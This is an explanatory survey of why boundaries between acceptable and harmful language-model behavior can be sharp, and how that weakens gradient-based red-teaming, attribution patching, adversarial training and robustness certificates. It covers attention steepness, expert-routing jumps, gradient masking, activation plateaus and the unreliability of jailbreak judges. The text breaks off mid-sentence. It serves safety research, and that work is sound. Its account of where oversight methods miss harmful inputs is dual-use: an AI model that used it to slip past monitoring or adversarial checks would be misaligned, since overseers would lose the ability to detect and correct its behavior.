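# Sharp boundaries between acceptable and harmful model behavior, and what they mean for gradient-based oversight

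## What the boundary is and how gradients are used to watch it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that build chat assistants on these models train them to refuse requests for harmful help, then test them for requests that get through anyway. Some of this work relies on gradients, the slopes that measure how a function's output would change if its input changed slightly. Computing a gradient takes little compute and covers every part of the input at once. Safety researchers use gradients to search for harmful outputs, trace a behavior to parts of the network, and train models to resist attacks. They also use related bounds on slope to help prove that small changes to an input cannot cause harm.

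A gradient describes a function only near one point. It gives some warning when a model drifts from acceptable to harmful behavior, but if the change happens across a very thin boundary, the gradient on the acceptable side can stay near zero almost up to the edge.

### From a request to a harm score

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model under attack that is asked for fake news. The model replies with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. Several steps separate the request from any verdict on the reply.

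Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so a prompt is a sequence of whole numbers, which *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) denotes x. A table called the embedding matrix then turns each number into a vector of real numbers, the token's embedding. There is no slope between token 512 and token 513 because nothing lies between them. Slopes do exist in the continuous space between their embeddings, though most points in that space correspond to no text.

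The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector at every token position. Each of these vectors is called an activation. The model uses the activation at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁), where n is the number of tokens in the reply.

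A judge then gives the reply a harm score, which is higher when the model's behavior on that input is more harmful. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model with instructions. A chosen threshold on the score separates acceptable behavior from harmful behavior. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) counted a reply as unsafe above 0.9 on their safety classifier but used 0.5 for a separate toxicity classifier, because the toxicity classifier was harder to trigger.

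*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a harm score f(x) and a threshold τ to define a safe region where f(x) < τ, an unsafe region where f(x) > τ and a boundary where f(x) = τ. This definition assumes that f is continuous. Without that assumption, the boundary must also include points where the score jumps across the threshold, since a score that jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 never equals a threshold of 0.5. Here x can be a prompt, its embeddings or an activation deep in the network, and a boundary that is thin in one of these spaces may be wide in another.

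Because replies are sampled, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A prompt's harm score may therefore mean the score of a single reply or the average over many. The average can change gradually even where the scores of single replies switch between 0 and 1.

### Shapes and slopes

Let x be the position along a straight line through embedding or activation space. Four shapes matter:

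| Shape | Meaning | Example | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | The value changes abruptly (a discontinuity) | f(x) = 0 for x < 0, and 1 for x ≥ 0 | 0 on both sides, none at x = 0 |
| Kink | The value is continuous but the slope changes abruptly | ReLU(x) = max(0, x) | 0 on the left, 1 on the right |
| Steep transition | The value changes smoothly but very fast | f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) | 25 at x = 0, below 0.005 beyond ±0.1 |
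| Plateau | The value barely changes | f(x) = 0.1 + 0.001x | 0.001 everywhere |

The steep curve has a plateau on each side. An experimenter who measures it only at intervals of 0.5 cannot tell it from a jump, although only the steep curve has a slope everywhere.

The slope of a function of one variable is its derivative. A function of many variables has one slope for each variable, and the vector of these slopes is the gradient, ∇f. Computers calculate the gradient with a backward pass. After running the network from input to output, they work back from output to input, multiplying slopes together by the chain rule. One backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every embedding and activation, and it takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the model once.

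Multiplying the gradient of a function f at a point a by a step δ gives a first-order estimate of the change in f, ∇f(a)·δ. In one dimension, this estimate follows the tangent line. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives its error as ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. For smooth functions, which include most standard parts of a language model, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the step size.

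On the steep curve in the table, the steps would have to be tiny for that to help. For a step from x = −0.1 to x = 0.1, the slope at the start is about 0.0045, so the first-order estimate is a rise of 0.0009. The true rise is 0.9999, about a thousand times as much, and adding the curvature term raises the estimate only to 0.01. For a step of the same length from x = 0, where the slope is 25, the first-order estimate is a rise of 5, but the true rise is 0.5. A gradient-based estimate can therefore be far too small or far too large on the same curve, depending on the starting point.

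The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over a stated region. It is 1 for ReLU and 25 for the steep curve. The step function has none, because its outputs on either side of zero differ by 1 however close the inputs are. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the harm score, an input with score f(x) below the threshold τ must move at least (τ − f(x))/L to reach it. At x = −0.1 on the steep curve, with τ at 0.5, that guarantees a safe distance of 0.02. The boundary is 0.1 away, so the guarantee is correct but covers only a fifth of the safe distance.

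Bhatt and colleagues point out that a smaller constant means a wider band of inputs with scores close to the threshold. The band's width is a reasonable measure of sharpness, but only relative to the distance between ordinary prompts. A transition 0.2 wide is sharp if ordinary prompts lie 10 units apart, and gentle if they lie 0.1 apart.

### Refusal, verdicts and harm

"The boundary" can mean the place where the model starts to refuse, where a judge calls the output harmful, or where people think harm begins. These places often differ. For example, a judge that looks for refusal phrases counts the joking Tesla headline as a successful attack because it is not a refusal, but a human reader may well decide that the headline could not plausibly hurt anyone.

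The refusal boundary depends on the model and on the wording of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise in full and refused the one that began more bluntly. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore moved the emphasis of safety training from the request to the output. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score between 0 and 1, with intermediate values for borderline violations. (That scale runs opposite to a harm score: 1 means full compliance with the policy.)

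Where a model should start refusing also depends on the product. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) uses political persuasion as its example. A deployment may need to refuse targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. The paper writes the intended policy as a step function, equal to 1 for prompts the model should refuse and 0 for the rest. The trained model's refusal probability changes more gradually, which is a defect here because the intended policy is sharp, and the model can end up refusing harmless requests.

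The boundary between acceptable and harmful replies depends on which judge is used and where its cutoff is set. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to identical outputs from two older open-weight models. On the 1,040 replies that a human annotator also labeled, all eight agreed on 928. The remaining 112 contained 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator counted as successful attacks, so the judges disagreed on most of the successful attacks. Changing only the cutoff also made a large difference. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, a cutoff of 3 gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

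Moving the cutoff barely changed the verdicts of another of their judges, which scored replies from 0 to 10, because its scores clustered at the two ends. A judge like that is close to a step function itself, and can make a boundary look sharp even where the model's replies change gradually. Judges also miss many harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that, on 596 replies labeled by human majority vote, a dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three small language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%.

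People do not agree on a single line either. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). A language model had written the prompts at graded levels of harm. Average ratings rose with the intended level, with a rank correlation of 0.59, and people disagreed most in the middle-to-high range. This suggests a gradual boundary, although a smooth average could also come from people who each have a sharp line in a different place. The raters saw only requests, not a model's replies.

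These distinctions matter because each gradient is the gradient of one particular function. Backpropagating from a classifier's score gives the gradient of that score, and backpropagating from the probability of a refusal gives the gradient of that probability, but we can't backpropagate through a person's judgment. A method can therefore follow its gradient correctly and still find the wrong boundary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers evidence that automated attacks mostly break refusal, without making the content more harmful as the search continues. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately internally.

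### What the oversight methods need from a gradient

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that produce harmful outputs. In the gradient-based version, Wichers and colleagues backpropagate from a classifier's safety score through the model to the prompt, then change the prompt to lower the score. Sampling a token has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the Gumbel softmax, a differentiable approximation that passes on a weighted mixture of tokens. The search needs a nonzero gradient, since a flat score gives it no direction, and that gradient must lead toward real harmful text.

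Researchers use attribution to look for the parts of a network that cause an output. Activation patching replaces one activation with the corresponding one from another run and measures the actual change in the output. Because this takes a separate run for every component, researchers often use attribution patching, a first-order estimate of the same change, which Zhang and Wang describe as replacing many interventions with a single backward pass. The estimate is accurate if the output's slope at the original activation stays roughly the same all the way to the replacement.

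Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop. In the version Fu and Wang study, an inner step searches for the small change to a prompt's embeddings that makes a harmful reply most probable, and an outer step adjusts the model to prefer a safe reply despite that change. The inner step follows gradients, and it must find a change close to the worst case for the training to work. If gradients become uninformative while harmful inputs still exist nearby, which is called gradient masking, the model trains against weak attacks and looks safer than it is.

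A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's behavior stays acceptable for every input within a stated distance or set of edits. The motive in *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, is that good average behavior gives little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare unsafe states. The gradient at one point cannot prove this. The proof needs a bound over the whole region, such as a Lipschitz constant, and a steep transition anywhere in the region makes such a bound weak.

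### The question

Boundaries in real language models may be sharp enough to cause problems for these methods. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) finds that activations sit in basins separated by barriers, where a small change in the input produces a large change later in the model. These basins resemble what other researchers call stable regions, which are parts of activation space where the output stays nearly constant, with steep transitions at the edges. But a barrier between two activations need not be a boundary between acceptable and harmful behavior, and a steep slope still has a gradient to follow. A search that starts on the slope may do very well, even though the region covered by a Lipschitz certificate for the same model shrinks to almost nothing.

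## Mathematical analysis of where a language model can jump, bend or stay smooth

Coarse measurements cannot distinguish a steep slope from a jump, but we can often tell which is possible from how a model is built. Adding, multiplying or chaining continuous functions produces a continuous function, and the same holds for smooth functions. So a model's output can jump only if at least one of its parts does, and it is smooth if every part is smooth. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has only a few kinds of parts, so we can check each kind.

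### ReLU networks bend

Much of a transformer consists of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. In early transformers that function was ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

A ReLU neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to the weighted sum of its inputs. A network made only of these neurons computes a single linear function across all inputs that turn on the same neurons. Those inputs form a flat-sided region called a polytope. The gradient is constant inside each polytope and changes abruptly at its borders. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) credits Nair and Hinton with observing that N neurons can create 2ᴺ of these regions.

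In principle, that lets a small network bend extremely often. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that needs only 3n + 4 neurons, so 64 neurons are enough for about a million teeth. The gradient on one tooth is useless for predicting the next. But adding modest random noise to the weights removes most of the teeth.

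Ordinary networks bend much less. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialized network, the average number of polytopes along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, N. Their small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits roughly followed this rule. Throughout training, the distance from a typical input to the nearest border was between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. With 200 neurons, that is about 0.002 to 0.0075, and the gradient predicts the network's output exactly only within that distance.

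Most of these polytope borders hardly matter, because crossing one switches a single neuron on or off. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation from one prompt to an unrelated one. Hundreds or thousands of neurons switched sign but the output changed sharply only once, so a polytope border is a poor guide to where behavior changes.

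### The standard parts are smooth

Newer language models mostly replace ReLU with functions that round off its corner. GeLU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both are close to ReLU far from zero, and neither is steep. GeLU's largest slope is 1.1289, according to *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025).

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. It is smooth, and *LAWS* (2026) notes that its Lipschitz constant is only ½ in Euclidean distance, so any steepness in its output must come from scores that change quickly.

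Normalization layers subtract the mean of an activation vector from each entry and divide by the standard deviation. The division would fail if all the entries were equal, so software adds a small constant ε to the variance. With ε at 0.00001, a common setting, the slope near such a vector can reach about 316 times the layer's learned scale. The entries of ordinary activation vectors vary far more, so the slope near them is moderate.

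*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with these parts is analytic in its input embeddings if its activation function is analytic, as GeLU is, and ε is above zero. An analytic function has derivatives of every order and equals its Taylor series near each point, so such a transformer has no jumps or kinks anywhere in embedding space.

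An analytic function that is constant on any small region is constant everywhere, so a non-constant analytic model has no perfectly flat plateaus. In exact arithmetic, its gradient is nonzero at almost every point, though on a plateau it may be far too small to be useful.

Computers don't use exact arithmetic. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in microscopic steps. Most steps left the final activation exactly unchanged, and a few made it jump. The jumps were tiny, and the total drift averaged at most about 0.015 in every test set.

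Rounding errors matter mainly when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues chose an embedding of "The capital of France is" that produced such a tie and tested a grid of points around it, within 10⁻⁸ in each direction. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighboring points. Estimating a slope by comparing outputs at two extremely close inputs is therefore risky, because the result may be zero or enormous. Backpropagation avoids that particular problem because it computes slopes from formulas.

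### Attention can be steep

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions that position can attend to. The weights come from a softmax over dot products, which measure how well the vector at one position matches the vector at another.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The idea is easiest to see when each token is a single number and all the weight matrices equal 1. The output at position 1 is then

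f₁ = Σⱼ softmax(x₁xⱼ) · xⱼ

where the sum runs over all N tokens. At x₁ = 0 every product is zero, so all tokens get equal weight and the output is their plain average. Raising x₁ slightly moves weight toward tokens with large positive values. The more spread out the tokens are, the faster the average moves.

The slope at that point equals the variance of the inputs plus 1/N. For the inputs 0, c and −c it is (2c² + 1)/3, which is 1 when c = 1, 67 when c = 10 and 6,667 when c = 100. The slope has no upper limit because c can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that uses distances instead of dot products. Its slope does have an upper limit for a fixed number of tokens if two of its weight matrices are equal.

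In a real transformer, normalization keeps the inputs to attention within some radius R, and on a bounded region the constant is finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that it then grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens, n. For the masked attention that chat models use, in which each token can see only itself and earlier tokens, their bound is

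√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

Here A is the matrix that determines the dot products, V is the matrix that multiplies the averaged vectors, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

Their proof for very large token vectors shows where the square root comes from. When the vectors are very large, softmax puts nearly all the weight at each position on a single token. Suppose all n positions put their weight on the same token, and V leaves vectors unchanged. Moving that token by a distance δ then moves all n outputs by δ, so the combined change has length √(nδ²), or √n · δ.

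Castin and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for attention without the mask. Some inputs reach a constant of at least √(n − 1)/2, as long as n is below a limit that grows exponentially with R². They checked that GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, stay below that limit in practice. The worst case can therefore be about ten times as steep for a 10,000-token prompt as for a 100-token prompt.

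The local constant usually grew more slowly on real text. In BERT, it grew roughly with the fourth root of n on passages of up to 100 tokens. But in pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than the square root of n, apparently because the token vectors also changed in size as the passages got longer.

Even √n is not very steep for a single layer, but Lipschitz constants multiply when layers are chained. Thirty layers that each have a constant of 2 have a combined bound of 2³⁰, about a billion. The true constant reaches this bound only if every layer stretches the same change as much as it can, which is unlikely. Extremely steep transitions are therefore mathematically possible in a smooth model, but experiments are needed to find out whether they occur.

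### Where true jumps come from

Because tokens are discrete, a model that is perfectly smooth in embedding space can still change its answer completely after a one-word edit.

Many large language models also contain mixture-of-experts layers, whose output jumps at some points in activation space. Each of these layers has several blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that scores each expert for each token. Only the k highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds their outputs using softmax weights.

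Suppose k is 2 and three experts score 2, 1.001 and 1. The two that run have weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. A tiny change in the activation can swap the order of the two lower scores, so that a different expert gets the 0.27 weight. However small the change, the layer's output then jumps by about 0.27 times the difference between those two experts' outputs. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an extreme example with k = 1, in which one expert always outputs 1 and the other always outputs −1, so the layer's output is a step function even though the router's scores are smooth.

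Backpropagation misses these swaps because, as *ProbMoE* (2026) explains, it treats the chosen experts as fixed and computes only how their weights would change. The gradient is correct on each side of the jump but does not reflect the jump itself.

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, studied how easily an activation reaches such a border. They proved that an activation under continual random noise eventually hits one, and that the first hit is almost certainly a tie between just two experts. Once the typical random displacement equals the distance to the nearest border, the activation has at least a 32% chance of having crossed. An attacker who chooses the direction should be able to push it across more reliably than random noise does.

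In a small image model with 32 experts, at a point chosen for its large gap, the difference in output persisted as the step across the routing border shrank toward zero. Phasing in any expert whose score was just below the cutoff removed the jumps. In a small language model, this change used half an extra expert per token on average and slightly lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error), from 35.5 to 34.4. Designers could therefore avoid routing jumps by using some extra compute.

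The next possible jump is in choosing a token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, or logit. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and the second token's logit minus the first's moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the greedy choice switches from the first token to the second. Under ordinary sampling, the second token's probability only rises from 0.4975 to 0.5025. In general, if the logit difference is Δ, the second token's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where T is a setting called temperature. The slope of this curve at a tie is 1/(4T), so the curve gets steeper there as the temperature falls, and it becomes the greedy step in the limit of zero temperature.

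The same argument extends to whole replies. If h(y) is the harm score of reply y, the average harm score for an input x is

H(x) = Σᵧ p(y | x) · h(y)

where the sum covers every possible reply up to some maximum length. Each probability is a product of smooth functions, so if the model itself is smooth, H is smooth in the embeddings even when a yes/no judge makes every h(y) either 0 or 1. Under greedy decoding only one reply has probability 1, and H inherits every jump.

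In practice, many samplers discard all but the most likely tokens, which reintroduces jumps at the cutoff. The average also has to be estimated from samples, because there are too many possible replies to add up. If one reply in a million is harmful, almost every sample scores 0 and the measured average looks flat.

Some monitoring tools add more jumps. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, which researchers try to interpret. Some sparse autoencoders keep only the k largest features, so they jump at ties, as expert routing does. Others use JumpReLU, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as z when z is above a threshold θ and zero otherwise. With θ = 1, the feature jumps from 0 to 1 as z passes the threshold, and its slope just below the threshold is zero.

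Training the threshold θ takes a workaround, because a small change in θ usually has no effect on the output. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) replaces the true slope with an artificial one in a narrow window around the threshold. The tool produces the jump in such a feature, and the model's own activation may be changing smoothly at that point.

### What backpropagation returns at a kink

A function has no single correct slope at a kink, but software still has to return a value. For ReLU at zero, PyTorch and TensorFlow return 0. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, show that this choice can give a wrong slope, using the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The function equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns 0 at x = 0.

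The Clarke subdifferential is the standard generalization of the gradient. At a kink, it consists of the limits of the gradient as points where it exists approach the kink, plus everything between those limits. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke subdifferential is the interval from 0 to 1 and the libraries' choice of 0 is legitimate.

Backpropagation can return a value outside a function's Clarke subdifferential even when the derivative it uses for each component is in that component's subdifferential. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has slope ½ below zero and 1 above it, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval from ½ to 1. With the convention ReLU′(0) = 0, backpropagation returns 0, which is outside that interval.

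Lee and colleagues proved that this cannot happen for a broad class of networks in which every neuron has its own bias, an adjustable constant added to its weighted sum. In those networks, backpropagation returns the correct gradient wherever one exists and a member of the Clarke subdifferential elsewhere. But their theorem concerns gradients with respect to the weights, which training uses, while red-teaming and attribution mostly use gradients with respect to inputs or activations.

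Bolte and Pauwels proved in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) that the output of backpropagation belongs to what they call a conservative field. This means that adding up the slopes along a path, each multiplied by a tiny step, gives the true total change, even if the slopes at isolated kinks are wrong. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, this property is enough to prove that the standard training method converges.

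People often summarize these results by saying that networks are differentiable "almost everywhere", meaning that the exceptions have zero volume. This provides little assurance for oversight, because a step function is also differentiable almost everywhere, with a slope of zero at every point except the jump.

A set with no volume can still have points arbitrarily close to every point in the space. Tran Huu and colleagues give the example of the fractions on the number line, which have a total length of zero even though there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. The guarantee covers only the chance of landing exactly on a kink, so an oversight method that takes a step of ordinary length may still cross hundreds of kinks.

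Low-precision arithmetic weakens even that guarantee, because rounding makes exact ties common. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, tested image networks with a component that takes the maximum of several values. In 16-bit arithmetic, choosing a different valid slope at ties changed the gradient across essentially all the weight settings. Language models often run in 16-bit arithmetic too, but rarely contain that component.

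### A smooth curve can mislead as much as a kink

Getting rid of every kink would not solve the problem. Suppose that an activation moves along a straight line from a = 0, where the model refuses a request, to a = 1, where it complies, and that the probability of a harmful reply is

p(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(a − 1/2)))

This logistic curve has the same shape as the steep transition described earlier, and it is analytic for every k. Its slope is k · p · (1 − p). Because the step has length 1, the first-order estimate equals the slope at a = 0.

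| | k = 10 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at a = 0 | 0.0067 | 0.000000002 |
| Change predicted from the slope at a = 0 | 0.066 | 0.00000008 |
| True change from a = 0 to a = 1 | 0.987 | almost 1 |
| Steepest slope, at a = 1/2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Distance over which p rises from 10% to 90% | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The estimate is too small by a factor of about 15 for k = 10 and about 12 million for k = 40. Ranking activations by this estimate would put an activation that completely reverses the model's behavior near the bottom of the list.

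Using higher derivatives doesn't fix the estimate. Including curvature raises it to 0.39 for k = 10, but only to 0.0000017 for k = 40. Adding more terms eventually makes the estimate worse, because the Taylor series around a = 0 converges only up to a distance of √(1/4 + π²/k²), which is 0.59 for k = 10 and 0.51 for k = 40. Both distances are well short of the end of the step.

The curve ReLU(10(a − 0.45)) − ReLU(10(a − 0.55)), built from two ReLU neurons, has a similar shape to the k = 40 curve. It is exactly 0 up to a = 0.45, rises in a straight line to 1 at a = 0.55 and stays there. The slope at the start predicts no change for this curve and a change of 0.00000008 for the smooth one. Both predictions are wrong by almost the same amount, as is the prediction for a true jump at a = 1/2. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how long the step is compared with the distance over which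 the slope changes.

On this particular curve, using the log-odds as the output instead of the probability fixes the problem. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal k(a − 1/2), which is a straight line in a. For k = 40 their slope is 40 everywhere, so the first-order estimate of their change is exact. The plateau came entirely from converting logits into probabilities.

Switching to logits removes a plateau only if the logits themselves change steadily. In the dissimilar prompt pairs that Janiak and colleagues tested, the difference between the two leading logits also stayed nearly flat and then changed sharply, so the switch would not have removed those plateaus.

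## Experiments that move an activation from one prompt to another

The flat-then-sharp curves in those prompt pairs come from an experiment that needs only two prompts and one model. Take one of the pairs that Janiak and colleagues used: "The house at the end of the street was very", and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very". The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and record the activation after the first layer, at the last token. Call it A.
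2. Do the same for the second prompt and call the result B.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace A with A + α(B − A), where α is a number from 0 to 1. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Measure the distance between the final-layer activation in this run and the one in the original run.
5. Repeat for many values of α and plot the distance against α.

If F is the function that the remaining layers compute, the distance is

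d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1, so a straight line has a slope of 1. At a slope of 10, the whole change would fit into a tenth of the distance between the two activations. The curve therefore shows the width of a transition relative to the distance between prompts.

The tokens before the last one stay as they were in the first prompt. Both prompts in the house pair share those tokens, so α = 1 reproduces the second prompt exactly. If the two prompts are unrelated, α = 1 puts the second prompt's last activation inside the first prompt's text.

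### Stable regions in OLMo and Qwen2

Janiak and colleagues ran the first systematic study of this kind, on five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve from "very" to "in" stays flat, rises sharply once and flattens again. The curve between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" is nearly straight.

They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In models with random weights, the typical curve was close to straight. It became sharper during training, and larger models in both families had sharper curves than smaller ones. They also mapped the outputs of OLMo-7B over a plane through three activations, coloring each point by which of the three outputs it resembled. Before training, the colors blended smoothly, but by 2.75 trillion training tokens they had separated into the stable regions, which appear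 as solid patches with narrow borders.

The 50 values of α were about 0.02 apart, which is too coarse to rule out true jumps. These models have no expert routing, though, so steep transitions are more likely than jumps.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that each region groups prompts with similar meanings, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the regions exist. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs of prompts with the straightest curves consistently shared their last token, while the pairs with slopes above 10 had different last tokens. One pair with a straight curve consists of a passage about striking up a tune and another about the sale of furniture, both ending in "the". After a single layer, the activation at the last token may represent little more than the word itself. The curves for similar and dissimilar prompts were also less distinct from each other in larger Qwen2 models.

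Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 neurons in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switch on or off along a path that crosses one region's border. This count leaves out the other layers and compares only the two ends of the path, so the true number of polytope borders crossed is higher. A region's border is therefore more than one neuron's kink, and it may be a place where many small bends cluster. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation Plateaus* that neurons in GPT-2 Large switch on or off at a moderately higher rate near a border than elsewhere on the path.

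Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) does report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, using rotations of the activation instead of straight-line moves. The exception may therefore depend on the version of Gemma or the method of measurement. Gemma's activations also seem to be arranged differently. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) sorts activations into clusters and reports that those of Gemma-2-2B mostly followed particular tokens, while those of Llama-3.1-8B mostly followed broader topics. However, these clusters only show where activations are common, so they don't show where the output is stable.

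### How layers build a plateau

The curves also depend on where the experimenter inserts the activation. When Janiak and colleagues inserted it after layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still rose sharply near the middle.

To find the reason, Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the activation in GPT-2 Large after every layer that followed the insertion. They found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the border between them. The effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the insertion and the measurement, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

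A made-up example shows how this can happen without any steep layer. Suppose each layer moves a point at position x between A and B to 3x² − 2x³. This curve is flat at both ends and has a slope of only 1.5 in the middle. Six such layers in a row have a combined slope of 1.5⁶, or about 11, in the middle. A point that starts 40% of the way from A to B passes through 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%, and ends at 0.2%.

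Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which part of the layer produces the plateaus by freezing one type of component at a time, fixing its output at its average over the path. Freezing attention changed the curves slightly. Freezing the MLP blocks, which contain the layer's neurons, removed the plateaus completely. The slopes of the MLP blocks, measured directly, were also low on the plateaus and spiked at the border.

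Normalization was another possible cause of the plateaus, because it can make a model look as if it were correcting errors. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads and found that later parts of the model made up for some of the loss. Possibly 30% of that compensation came from a change in the normalization factor. But Shinkle and Heimersheim got almost identical plateaus from a version of GPT-2 Large without normalization layers. That version was made by further training an ordinary GPT-2, so its neurons may have learned to do what normalization had done.

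Work on hardware faults has produced similar results. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that later computation in three language models damped errors inserted in early and middle layers, while errors in the final layers directly affected the output.

### Why plateaus might exist

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, had a theoretical reason to look for plateaus. Many interpretability researchers think that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and that it has more features than the space has dimensions, which they call superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also registers slightly on the others. If the model computes with features stored this way, the resulting small errors may build up from layer to layer unless something removes them.

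Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions. A step of length 1 in a random direction registers about 1/√768, or 0.036, on a typical feature, while a step of length 1 along a feature registers 1 on that feature. A layer that set every reading below 0.2 to zero would erase the random step but keep the step along the feature. If layers correct errors this way, there should be a plateau around every real activation, and it should be shorter along a feature than in a random direction.

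*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes an error-correction circuit of this general kind. One of the paper's error bounds assumes fewer active features than the cube root of the number of dimensions, which would be about 9 for GPT-2 small, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel suppose that about 100 are active. The theory gives a reason to expect plateaus but doesn't predict their width in a real model.

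Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations from GPT-2 small in random directions. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities changed immediately. Heimersheim warned that this might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations.

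The second prediction also seemed to hold, since moving toward another real activation ended the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction. But Heimersheim became less confident in this result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better set of comparison directions. Much of the difference may have come from the random directions used in the original comparison.

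Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a stricter test. They estimated feature directions by averaging the difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Then they rotated activations toward one such direction, toward another and toward mixtures of the two, and recorded how far each rotation had to go to end the plateau. They fitted the results to the curve

(x/r₁)ᵖ + (y/r₂)ᵖ = 1

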